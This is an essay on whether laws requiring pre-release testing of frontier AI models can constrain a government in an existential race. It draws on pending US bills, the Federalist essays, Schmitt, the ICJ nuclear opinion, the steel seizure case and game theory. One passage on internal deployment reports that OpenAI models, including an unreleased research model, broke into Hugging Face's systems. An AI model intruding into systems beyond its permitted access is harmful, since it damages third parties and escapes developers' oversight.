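# Whether a legal release gate for AI can bind a state in existential rivalry

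## Release gates, waivers and existential rivalry

A release gate is a law that forbids deploying an AI model until it has passed set tests or received official approval. The United States already regulates cars, medicines and nuclear technology in roughly this way. Proposals for AI gates aim mainly at frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, because a model that speeds up research could also help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack.

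But testing takes time, and other countries build frontier models too. A government that believes a rival is about to overtake it may see its own gate as a danger and may want to release a model before the testers finish. Whether the law can stop it is disputed. One view is that it cannot. James Madison called a written limit that nothing but the text enforces a "parchment barrier", and many framers of the US Constitution expected little from such barriers, as Louis Michael Seidman recounts in the online law journal Jotwell. Another view is that lawmakers can design the rule so that leaders would lose more by breaking it than they would gain.

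The dispute matters in practice because whoever drafts a gate must decide how to handle waivers. A waiver is an official decision, made under the law itself, to let a release go ahead without meeting the gate's requirements. The law can rule waivers out, make them slow, or merely make them burdensome and public.

### What a gate requires and who runs it

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a release gate for any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over, on request, the system's code, training data and model weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and the fine for a breach would be at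 least $1 million a day.

The bill sets no pass mark. The department reports on the risks it finds, but a developer with a bad report may still release its system. Under a full release gate, release depends on the result. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a gate by requiring approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Some arrangements resemble gates but lack the power to hold a model back. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may voluntarily offer models for federal cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require them to give the government access, but not to wait for approval or fix what the testers found, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed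 a proposed framework with a mandatory evaluation in which the evaluator cannot block deployment, and a developer may ship if the evaluator misses a deadline. Such a gate depends on the agency having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

In December 2026 the United States had no federal law requiring a risk evaluation before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* notes. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but they center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*.

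*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes two candidates for running a real release gate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could make the decision itself, though its $15 million budget is too small for systematic work. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, whom the AI companies would pay. Sexton sees a risk that these auditors would become rubber stamps for the industry, and a risk that a government agency with release authority would give the White House a way to interfere.

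White House interference matters more in a rivalry, because an agency will find it hard to refuse a president it answers to. The executive already has a good deal of informal control. In June 2026 it used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, compares the White House's overall role to a licensing regime. But this informal control does not legally require anyone to test. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the administration had no authority to make vetting mandatory. If they are right, a binding gate needs an act of Congress.

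### What counts as release

A gate applies only to what the law defines as release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it.

That leaves a lot of activity the gate doesn't cover. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organization that developed it. Companies use models this way to write code, run experiments and help design the next model, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. The bill's duty to take part in testing and its daily fine do apply to developers who never release anything. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials can request materials only from companies they know about, and a purely internal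 system gives them no sign that it exists.

Other laws draw the line elsewhere. California and New York tie public reporting to external deployment, but they also require large developers to assess the risks of using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither statute defines "extensively". The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, which probably includes much internal deployment, though the boundaries remain untested. Unreleased models can do harm outside the company that built them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role.

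The same problem is more serious when a government uses the model itself. If a company gives a model to an intelligence agency, the model leaves the developer's custody, which seems to meet the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of deployment. If the agency's officers instead use the model on the company's premises, a lawyer could argue that it never left custody. A model that the agency built and kept for itself would never be "deployed" in the bill's sense. A state does not need to sell a model to the public to use it for cyber operations or weapons research, so a gate that applies only to public release may not cover the uses that matter most in a contest between states.

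### Binding the developer and binding the state

Discussions of AI gates often run two questions together: whether the gate binds the developer, and whether it binds the state that wrote it.

Binding the developer is a problem of ordinary law enforcement, for which the state has inspectors, prosecutors and courts. A penalty of $1 million a day might not deter a company with revenues in the billions, but a legislature can raise it.

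Nothing comparable stands over the state. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, distinguish ordinary domestic law, which the state's institutions administer, from constitutional and international law, which govern the state itself. The basic difficulty with the second kind, according to Levinson's later book, *Law for Leviathan*, is that it has to work without a super-state to enforce it. Legislators write a release gate as ordinary law, addressed to companies. But once the president wants the model released, the same statute has to restrain the president too. The fine on the developer is then not much help, because federal prosecutors would have to punish a company for doing what the head of their own government had asked.

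The two answers can differ within a single bill. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

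The bill did restrain the government in one respect, by limiting its power to stop a model. No federal actor could restrict a model on those grounds except through the bill's emergency orders, a final order lapsed after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could go to court. These limits would not constrain a government in a hurry to release a model.

A state can be subject to its own statute because "the state" is several bodies with different powers. The executive can waive the gate or defy it, the legislature can repeal it, and judges, officials and voters can make any of these steps difficult. In practice, whether a gate binds the state depends mostly on whether it constrains the executive and whether the legislature leaves it in place.

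### Existential rivalry

An existential rivalry is a contest in which a state's leaders believe that losing would threaten the state's survival as an independent country. The term does not cover contests in which they risk losing only an export market or an election.

A rivalry counts as existential if leaders believe it is, whether or not they are right. Leaders act on their own estimates, so a president who wrongly thinks a rival's model could disable the country's defenses will feel the same pressure to skip the tests as one who is right. A drawback of this definition is that outsiders cannot observe belief directly. A leader may claim to fear for the nation in order to help a favored company, and the written record can look the same as it would if the fear were real.

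Not every AI race is an existential rivalry. The Trump administration began by promising to secure American dominance in AI, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course Increasing Oversight of AI*, but someone can want dominance and still think the country would survive coming second.

In a hypothetical case, the law requires 60 days of testing before an AI model is released. As testing begins, intelligence agencies report that a rival state will deploy a comparable model in 30 days, and advisers ask the president to release the domestic model now. If the president obeys the law and the report is accurate, the rival will have such a model in use 30 days before the home country does. Releasing now would instead give the home country a 30-day lead, but with an untested model. The president could also match the rival's date by releasing on day 30, with half the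 testing done. No one involved in the decision knows for certain whether the report is accurate or what a 30-day lead would be worth.

### Four ways out of a gate

The president in this case could get around the 60 days by four routes:

- With a waiver, the president signs a finding of emergency under a clause of the act, and the developer releases the model lawfully on day 10.
- Repeal removes the rule itself, as when the Trump administration rescinded Biden-era executive orders on AI security.
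- In an open breach, the president announces that national survival comes first and tells the developer to release, with no legal basis.
- Evasion means escaping the rule without an official waiver, for instance by keeping the model inside the company and letting government staff use it there.

A president can rescind an executive order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress, which may not be possible in 30 days.

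Evasion covers the widest range of conduct. A government can act in secret, redefine the law's terms (for example, by calling a wide rollout a "research test") or move the decision to a body the law does not cover. Some of this may be legal. Evasion also leaves the least evidence, which makes it harder to count how often governments keep their own rules.

### Three senses of "bind"

Whether a gate can bind a state in existential rivalry depends on what "bind" means. In the strictest sense, a rule binds if leaders never break it. In a weaker sense, it binds if leaders do what it forbids less often, or later, than they would without it. In a third sense, it binds if leaders break it only openly, so that legislators, courts and voters can respond. A lawful waiver counts as a break here, because the model is still released without the required tests.

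Assume that without the law the president would release on day 1. The three senses then give different verdicts on the same conduct.

| What the president does | Binds: never broken | Binds: broken less often or later | Binds: broken only in the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits the full 60 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes a waiver on day 20, after a required delay | No | Yes | Yes |
| Openly defies the law on day 1 | No | No | Yes |
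| Secretly gives the model to an agency on day 25, after officials held out | No | Yes | No |
| Secretly gives the model to an agency on day 1 | No | No | No |

A skeptic may therefore be right that no statute will stop a frightened president, and an advocate may also be right that the statute would allow nearly three weeks of testing.

The senses also require different evidence. One clear counterexample disproves the claim that leaders never break a rule. Showing that they break it less often requires many cases and some idea of what governments do when no such rule exists. The claim about openness is the hardest to check, because a successful secret breach does not appear in the record.

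### Three waiver designs

The impossible design allows no waiver, so any early release breaks the law unless the legislature changes it first. The slow design lets the president get a waiver, but only after a fixed delay or a time-consuming procedure such as a vote in Congress. The costly and public design lets the president waive the tests at once, but the president must sign and publish the decision and accept a stated consequence, such as compulsory hearings.

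The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no waiver clause, perhaps by oversight, so it belongs with the designs that make a waiver impossible. The idea of a law that even its maker cannot set aside is old. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which examines constitutions as devices for self-binding, quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings, who could not repeal a law they had made. In the Book of Daniel, which Spinoza cites, the king wants to spare Daniel from the lions but cannot undo his own decree.

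The political scientist Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca writes that people commit themselves either by restricting their own discretion or by imposing burdens on themselves that change the consequences of a choice. A law without waivers restricts discretion, while publicity and a stated price impose burdens. Delay does some of both, and how much it restricts discretion depends on the rival's timetable. If intelligence suggests the rival will release on day 30, a president who must wait 20 days for a waiver can still release first, but one who must wait 45 days cannot.

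## Why written limits may fail when survival is at stake

All three waiver designs assume that a president in a hurry will use the legal procedure, but one who believes the country is in mortal danger might ignore it along with the rest of the act. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison made the classic argument for expecting this in newspaper essays in 1787 and 1788 that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. The essays opposed, among other things, a proposal to forbid standing armies in peacetime. Both men wanted a stronger national government, so it suited them to argue that such limits do not work.

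### Ambition and fear

Madison gave two separate reasons why written limits fail, and the first is ambition. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he asked whether it was enough to mark the boundaries between legislature, executive and courts in a constitution and trust to "parchment barriers". Part of his evidence came from Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, which reviewed in 1783 and 1784 whether the state's government had kept to its constitution. The council found that the legislature had taken over executive powers, changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider. The printing rule is the closest thing in the essay to a release gate, because it made the government wait before acting, and Madison wrote that legislators broke it "without any apparent necessity".

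This record supports doubts that written limits hold in an existential rivalry less strongly than it first appears to. Madison blamed the war for only some of the legislature's breaches and attributed most to badly designed government. The executive's breaches support those doubts better, since a large share came from the necessities of war or from requests by Congress or the commander in chief. But Madison counted neither these breaches nor the occasions when the executive kept the rules under the same pressure.

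The second reason is fear. Madison wrote in *The Federalist 41* (1788) that "it is in vain to oppose constitutional barriers to the impulse of self-preservation." He argued that a country cannot sensibly limit its own defenses when it cannot limit its enemies' forces. When Charles VII of France began keeping a peacetime army in the fifteenth century, the rest of Europe had to follow or submit. Madison conceded that a constitution might prudently restrain its own government if it could also restrain every other nation. The argument applies easily to AI, because a domestic release gate binds domestic developers but not the rival's.

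Madison still thought the law should constrain armies. He thought the best protection was the union of the states, which would make a large army unnecessary, and the next best was the clause that stops Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. That clause is also only a written limit, but a frightened government has no need to break it, because it allows an army as long as Congress keeps voting to fund it. Madison's objection to written limits therefore applies mainly to flat prohibitions.

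### Limits that necessity breaks

Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 23* (1787) that nobody can list a country's future dangers in advance. Because those dangers are "infinite", he thought it unwise to put "constitutional shackles" on whoever is responsible for defense. He wanted the internal structure of the government that holds the power to protect the public instead. He accepted that his conclusion would not follow if someone could show that the dangers fall within "certain determinate limits". The drafter of a release gate could try to use that exception by pointing out that the gate delays a single act for 60 days and leaves every other means of defense alone.

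Three days later, Hamilton's *The Federalist 25* (1787) set out a dilemma for anyone drafting the army ban. If the ban covers only keeping an army once a danger has passed, the government itself will judge whether it has passed, and it can invent a threat or even provoke one. If the ban covers raising an army at all, the country can't prepare for an invasion until it has been invaded.

Lawmakers designing a release gate face a similar choice. Allowing early release in an emergency gives officials a reason to invent one, but allowing no exceptions may leave the country exposed. The risk of exposure is smaller for AI than it was for armies, because developers can still build a model and have it ready before the gate permits its release.

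Hamilton also cited Pennsylvania, which had just decided to raise troops in peacetime to deal with local disorder, although its bill of rights declared that the state ought not to keep armies in peacetime. Massachusetts, he noted, had raised troops against an insurrection without the consent of Congress that the Articles of Confederation required. His third example was Sparta, where nobody could serve as admiral twice. When Sparta's allies demanded Lysander back after a defeat, the Spartans gave him the powers of an admiral and the title of vice-admiral. The equivalent for an AI gate would be to evade it by redefining its terms.

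Hamilton concluded from these cases that every breach of a fundamental law, even a necessary one, weakens rulers' respect for the constitution and sets a precedent for breaches when there is less need or none. Madison made the same point in *The Federalist 41*. If they are right, a limit that leaders cannot keep is worse than no limit, because breaking it makes them more willing to break others.

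Neither essay shows this happening, though. In the Massachusetts case, according to the modern editors' note to *The Federalist 25*, the governor had discharged all the troops by mid-September 1787, three months before Hamilton wrote that the state was still paying them. That breach ended on its own, though one case doesn't settle whether emergency breaches spread. The warning also matters for waiver design, because a president who uses a lawful waiver releases the model early without breaking the statute. The harm Hamilton feared should therefore be smaller than under a gate that allows no waiver.

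### Who decides that there is an emergency

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later supported the Nazis, built a more radical theory around Hamilton's question of who judges the danger. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," Schmitt wrote in 1922, a line that Traub, in *It's Carl Schmitt's Moment*, describes as meant to shock. The exception is the emergency that the normal rules do not fit. According to Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, Schmitt started, like Hamilton, from the premise that lawmakers cannot anticipate the details of an emergency. Somebody must therefore decide both whether one exists and what to do about it, and Schmitt held that legal norms cannot constrain that decision.

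The last step does not follow from the others. Somebody must decide, but a statute can assign the decision to someone other than the person who wants to act. For example, a release gate could let only Congress declare the emergency. Schmitt's defenders can answer that in a real crisis the decision will pass to whoever is able to act, regardless of the statute. This is a claim about how governments behave, so it needs evidence from actual crises.

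*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, compares the aftermath of the September 11 attacks with the financial crisis of 2008. In both, Congress handed large new powers to the executive, a pattern they think Carl Schmitt explains well. Their book *The Executive Unbound* extends the argument to the modern presidency. According to Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, the book argues that neither law nor Congress nor the courts meaningfully constrain the federal executive in practice. According to a review in Law & Liberty, Posner and Vermeule regard the War Powers Act of 1973, which was supposed to limit presidents' power to fight without congressional approval, as a dead letter.

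They still think elections and public opinion constrain presidents. The same review quotes their view that the executive is "in some ways more constrained than ever before". If so, the wording of a release gate's waiver clause would matter much less than whether voters find out about an early release and object to it. A rule requiring the president to publish a waiver might help, but only if the president obeys it.

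There are at least three problems with relying on politics in this way:

- Voters can punish only what they know about, and a government can hand a model to an intelligence agency in secret.
- A leader may be sincere and wrong. A reviewer in The Austrian, a magazine of the libertarian Mises Institute, objects that judging a leader's sincerity offers no protection against one who means well but has radically mistaken beliefs. In an existential rivalry, that could be a president who honestly misreads the rival's progress.
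- In a severe scare, the public may want the model released as badly as the president does.

The theory also has trouble explaining its own exception, elections. Elections constrain presidents only because presidents follow the legal rules that require them to hold elections on time and leave office when they lose. If these rules hold without anyone forcing the president to follow them, other rules might too. Posner and Vermeule (2017) give part of an answer in *Demystifying Schmitt*. They argue that legal rules alone cannot keep a political system stable, because stability depends on political actors expecting one another to preserve it. But then a law's strength depends on expectations that can differ from one law to another, and the argument does not show that a release gate would be among the weak ones.

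### Treaties have the same problem

Madison's concession about binding every other nation suggests that a treaty could solve the problem. If the rival accepted the same gate, neither side would have to fear the other's untested models. But a treaty, like a constitution, has no super-state to enforce it. Goldsmith and Levinson argue that courts do not fill that gap inside a country because they control neither money nor armed force, so anyone who doubts treaties should have the same doubts about constitutions.

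Skeptics of treaties say that states often comply because the treaty requires nothing they wanted to refuse. Many countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had neither an interest in nuclear weapons nor the resources to build them. A good compliance record may therefore be a poor guide to whether states will comply when doing so would hurt their interests. Likewise, a release gate might work smoothly for years only because no president had badly wanted to skip it.

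Goldsmith and Levinson describe how states that deal with each other repeatedly may keep a costly rule for the sake of future cooperation. Within a country, popular presidents leave office after two terms, and national majorities accept some court decisions they dislike. Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on how well these mechanisms work. Existential rivalry especially strains the first mechanism, because a government that does not expect to survive has little to gain from future cooperation.

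The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its 1996 opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the court answered that this would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with "the very survival of a State" at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it.

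The tied vote put judges with opposing views of nuclear weapons on the same side. Judges Weeramantry and Koroma voted against the paragraph because they believed that using the weapons is always unlawful. Judge Guillaume voted against it because he held that international law cannot take away a weapon that is a state's last means of survival, and he read the Court's uncertainty as leaving states free to act. Vice-President Schwebel, who thought nuclear threats could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances, objected that the Court had found no law on the most important question before it. Judges Higgins and Shahabuddeen thought the Court could have given a definite answer, and Judge Oda thought it should have declined the request altogether.

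The judges in the majority also disagreed with one another. Judge Fleischhauer would have allowed the use of nuclear weapons as a last resort under very narrow conditions. Bedjaoui insisted that nobody could treat the uncertainty as permission, and that a state fighting for survival must still obey the basic rules of humanitarian law.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* reasoned that if nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, it would only be in the extreme case where a state's survival was at stake. The Court had thus left open the case where the answer mattered most. Koroma's complaint was closer to Hamilton's. He objected that the opinion let the states most likely to use the weapons judge for themselves whether they could lawfully do so.

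The opinion is advice about what the law says, so it is not evidence that states break clear rules. It also dealt with an unusual gap in the law, because states had banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty but the Court found no comparable general ban on nuclear ones. A release gate would be an explicit rule, so a judge could not easily find that the law failed to address the question. Guillaume's argument would still be an obstacle, because he thought no treaty could override the right of self-defense. A president's lawyers could make a similar claim about the constitutional power to defend the country.

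### The argument in three premises

Put together, the skeptical case against a release gate has three premises:

1. When leaders believe that the state's survival is at stake, what they stand to lose exceeds any penalty for breaking the gate.
2. The state that would have to enforce the gate is the party the gate is meant to bind.
3. Waiting for the tests is itself dangerous, because the rival may act first.

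If all three are true, leaders will release the model early.

The first premise compares the penalty with the wrong quantity. Early release does not turn certain defeat into certain survival. It changes the odds. Let Δp be the amount by which early release lowers the chance of defeat, and L the cost of defeat. Let C be the political cost, meaning what a leader loses by breaking or waiving a rule, such as votes, allies, office or the cooperation of officials and courts. Skipping the tests also adds some probability q of a disaster costing H. Early release is then worth it to the leader only if

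Δp × L > C + q × H

Suppose the loss from defeat (L) is 1,000, the political penalty for releasing early (C) is 20, and the risk of disaster is negligible. If releasing 30 days early cuts the chance of defeat by one percentage point, the expected gain is 10 and the leader should wait. If it cuts the chance by five points, the expected gain is 50 and the leader should release. The political penalty can restrain a leader even though it is tiny compared with the loss from defeat, as long as releasing early does little to reduce the chance of defeat.

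Even if a state places unlimited value on its survival, not every reduction in the chance of defeat would justify a breach, because a model powerful enough to decide a country's survival might also destroy the country if it failed or fell into the wrong hands. H would then be unlimited too, and the leader would have to compare Δp with q. Early release would make sense only if it was more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. The tests are the main way to find out how large q is.

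The second premise is true of the state as a whole but not of the president, whom the other branches can obstruct. Skeptics answer that those branches cannot stop a determined president. A critic in The Argument calls this reasoning circular, because courts are futile only against an executive who has already decided not to comply. The dispute is over whether presidents make that decision. In *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, a review of Posner and Vermeule's book, Mortenson observes that many legal rules work only through what most people would call voluntary compliance.

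The premise is much more convincing when everyone shares the president's fear. Legislators from the president's party may care more about its policies than about the powers of Congress, a weakness in Madison's system that Seidman also notes in a Jotwell review. In a 1788 letter quoted in Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* (2011), Madison wrote that if a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, "no written prohibitions on earth" would prevent the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court.

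Whether the third premise holds depends on the facts of each race. If the home country is six months ahead, a 60-day test uses up a third of its lead but leaves it ahead. If the two countries are level, the same test puts the home country two months behind. Even then, the damage depends on what the rival can do with its model in two months. The president will usually learn the rival's timetable from secret intelligence, which may be wrong and few people outside the executive can check. Hamilton's worry about invented threats is a reason to doubt the third premise when its only source is the government that wants the release.

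### The steel mills in 1952

One American case counts against the claim that wartime presidents override the law. In April 1952, with US troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman's defense secretary swore that a stoppage would endanger the war effort. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no authority to seize the mills. Truman returned the mills even though the Court had no force to make him comply, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed.

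The steel seizure case shows that a president can give up a measure he believes is vital to a war because a court tells him to. But losing in Korea would not have ended the United States, so the case can't show what a president would do in an existential rivalry. Obeying was also easier for Truman than it might have been, because he could have sought a court order delaying the strike under the Taft–Hartley Act, a labor law he disliked, and he faced strong opposition to the seizure in Congress and the press. Posner and Vermeule could fairly say that politics explains his compliance as well as law does.

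A court ruling may also come too late to enforce a release gate. The Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order. If a president released a model on the first day of a 60-day testing period and the courts moved at the same speed, they would rule with five days of testing left. Truman could return the steel mills, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but no court order can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

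## How a rule can enforce itself

When Truman gave back the steel mills, nobody had the power to make him do it. Political scientists call a rule self-enforcing if those in power keep it because they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. Such a rule doesn't need a super-state to enforce it, but it does need people inside the country who will punish those in power for breaking it. Most of the theory concerns when those people will act.

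### A ruler and two groups of citizens

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Weingast (1997) treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. He illustrates the problem with a game between one ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler moves first and either respects both groups' rights or violates the rights of one or both. The groups then simultaneously decide whether to resist. A group that resists loses something whether or not the resistance succeeds, and it succeeds only if both groups resist.

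Some illustrative numbers help. Each group starts with 8. A violation moves 3 from the victim to the ruler, and resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the victim keeps its 3 and the ruler loses office, a loss of 5. Suppose the ruler violates only A's rights:

| Who resists | A ends with | B ends with | Ruler gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Only A | 4 | 8 | +3 |
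| Only B | 5 | 7 | +3 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | −5 |

Whatever A does, B ends with 8 if it stays out and 7 if it resists, so B stays out. A can work this out, so it gives in, because resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5. The ruler takes the 3 at no risk. If the ruler then passes 1 of the 3 to B, B ends with 9 and has a positive reason to consent.

Groups that expect to face the same ruler again may do better. Suppose A will abandon B later if B abandons A now. Helping costs B 1 today and protects it from a possible loss of 3, so B should help if it thinks its chance of being the next victim is above one in three. This counts only one future round and gives it the same weight as the present. A bribe of 1 raises B's cost of helping to 2, so B should then help only if the chance is above two in three.

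Mutual defense is only one possible outcome. The ruler and B might also keep exploiting A indefinitely, and even groups that want to help each other may disagree about what counts as a violation. A clear public line makes mutual defense easier, though only by changing what each group expects of the other. If both groups know in advance which acts call for resistance, each can expect the other to respond when the ruler commits one.

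Weingast applied this theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had moved against one party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. When his successor James II turned on the Tories as well, leaders of both parties backed the invasion that drove him out. The settlement of 1689 listed royal acts that Parliament considered illegal, which gave both parties the same limits on the Crown to defend.

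*The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) credits the solution to the rise of agrarian capitalism, which produced economically independent elites, rather than to clever institutional design. If that is right, a clear line does little for groups that lack the economic independence to defend it. An AI company that depends on federal contracts may lack that independence.

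### The same game with a 60-day gate

In the 60-day scenario, the president is the ruler. At least five groups could punish the president for an early release: the two parties in Congress, the courts, the officials who run the tests, the developers still waiting for their own approvals, and voters.

The president can divide these groups as in the game. If the president lets one company release on day 10 while its competitors wait, that company gains and has no reason to object. The competitors lose sales, but suing the government is expensive and might invite retaliation. In Congress, the president's party is usually in B's position. It shares the credit for a bold decision and suffers politically if it opposes its own leader. It has a reason to resist mainly if it expects a future president from the other party to use the same precedent for something it would hate.

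The political damage from breaking the gate therefore depends on how many groups resist. In the earlier example, defeat counted as a loss of 1,000 and breaking the gate as a loss of 20. Ignoring accidents, the president would release early if that cut the chance of defeat by more than two percentage points. If only the opposition objects and the loss from breaking the gate drops to 5, any cut above half a point is enough. If both parties, the courts and the testing officials all resist and the loss rises to 40, early release has to cut the chance of defeat by more than four points.

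An AI release is harder to police than the violation in the game, where joint resistance gives the victim its property back. Nobody can recall published model weights, so resistance can punish the president but not undo the release. Resistance therefore works only as a deterrent, and only if the president expects it beforehand. The groups also have days to respond, whereas the English parties had years.

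### Officials who can refuse

A president usually needs officials to carry out an unlawful decision, and they can refuse faster than citizens can organize. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* argues that the main constraint on rulers comes from the administrators who implement policy. On this view, constitutional rules often have no effect by themselves, and reformers should focus on who holds administrative power and what those people gain by checking one another.

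*Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) models how officials choose whether to help a government break the law. The government announces an unlawful act, sees how many officials refuse to help, and then either persists or returns to legality. It can punish those who refused only if it persists, because once it returns to legality, the law protects people who disobeyed unlawful orders.

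An official therefore has to guess whether the government will persist. Suppose the official counts the punishment as a loss of 10 and staying out of an illegal act as a gain of 3. Refusing then makes sense if the chance that the government persists is below 30 percent. Officials' expectations can be self-fulfilling. If most put the chance below 30 percent, the government gets little help and backs down. If most put it higher, they help and the government carries on.

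Clear law can influence what officials expect one another to do. Dragu and Polborn (2013) make this argument about human rights laws in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*. If every administrator knows roughly what the law forbids, and knows that the others know it too, each can anticipate what colleagues will do when asked to take part in a violation.

But officials do not always refuse. Naqvi and colleagues mention the George W. Bush administration's decision to use illegitimate means to extract confessions at Guantánamo Bay. Officials carried out the order, and as a result the next administration found it could not try the same prisoners on the US mainland. Consequences that fall on a successor do little to deter the president who gives the order.

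Refusal is also a weaker check on an AI release than on most policies. A government that seizes steel mills needs managers and workers to keep them running for months. Releasing a model might take a handful of engineers one afternoon, and if any of a hundred people can publish the weights, the other ninety-nine can't prevent it by refusing. A drafter could make a release depend on more people, for example by forbidding cloud companies to host a new frontier model without a certificate from the testing agency. This wouldn't stop someone from posting the weights online, but it would make it hard for a few willing people to carry out a commercial launch on their own.

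### Why people with power support the rule

None of this explains why legislators or officials would want to defend a gate, especially one that blocks something they favor. Levinson finds two conditions in Madison's approach to this problem. The people the rules empower must have interests that align with the rules, and the arrangement that empowers them must be hard to change. A testing agency might meet the first condition if an accident with an untested model would ruin its reputation. It would meet the second only if the president could not easily replace its director.

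Madison never explained what makes such arrangements stable. Levinson looked for an answer in the social sciences and assembled several mechanisms, three of which apply readily to a release gate:

- **Coordination.** People who disagree about the best rule may still prefer a shared rule to none. One developer might want 30 days of testing and another 90, but once both plan their launches around 60, reopening the question is costly for everyone.
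- **Reciprocity.** A party in power may accept a limit because it expects to be out of power one day and will want its opponents to accept the same limit.
- **Interests that grow up around an institution.** Licensed auditors would earn their living from the tests. Large developers would have compliance departments that new competitors lack. Both would have reasons to lobby against repeal.

All of these mechanisms take time to develop, so a gate that Congress passed a year before a crisis would have few defenders of this kind. Levinson also suggests that the mechanisms protect institutions and procedures better than they protect particular outcomes. If so, a law that creates a testing agency with a staff and a budget should be harder to undo than a bare ban on early release. But even whole constitutions often fail to become entrenched. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization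 and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years.

A leader's own supporters may matter more than the opposition. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) starts from a leader's temptation to deny past supporters their promised rewards. Supporters can better protect themselves if they can meet as a council and judge the leader together. The president's party in Congress is a rough modern equivalent of such a council. Its members have a motive to defend a release gate if they see it as part of a bargain the president made with them, perhaps in return for their votes on something else.

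All of these explanations rest on self-interest. In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, Chafetz replies to Levinson that political morality also matters. Drawing on an Aristotelian tradition that influenced the framers of the US Constitution, Chafetz argues that people sometimes keep constitutional rules because they feel obliged to be ruled by the community's judgment of the public good. A president with this attitude might comply with the gate even when breaking it would do the president little harm.

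A president who sincerely believes that early release would save the country may instead feel a duty to break the gate. But the duty Chafetz describes is to accept what the community decides, so a president who felt it would ask Congress to change the law and abide by its answer. It is hard to say how many presidents would do this in an emergency, because observers usually can't tell whether a leader obeys out of duty or prudence.

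### What the law adds if politics does the enforcing

A law can help voters, legislators and officials enforce it by stating publicly which acts count as wrong. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) explain why in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, without assuming a central authority that punishes violations or a natural inclination to obey. In their account, ordinary people enforce rules by withdrawing cooperation from violators or damaging their reputations. This works only if enough people have a reason to join in and they agree about what deserves punishment, and the law can supply that agreement.

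Suppose a president releases a model after 20 days of testing and no law sets a minimum. Some experts call 20 days reckless and others call it sufficient, and a legislator who wants to object cannot be sure that anyone else will. Under a 60-day law, everyone knows that a release on day 20 is illegal. A law that required only "adequate" testing would bring back most of the disagreement.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, this kind of enforcement needs law that is, among other things, clear, open, stable and universal. Universality is a particular problem for AI gates. If the law exempts some developers from the start, the others will have less reason to defend it. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they do not yet know how to build legal order in places that lack it. A new release gate in the United States would have an easier start, because the country already has courts, agencies and habits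 of compliance.

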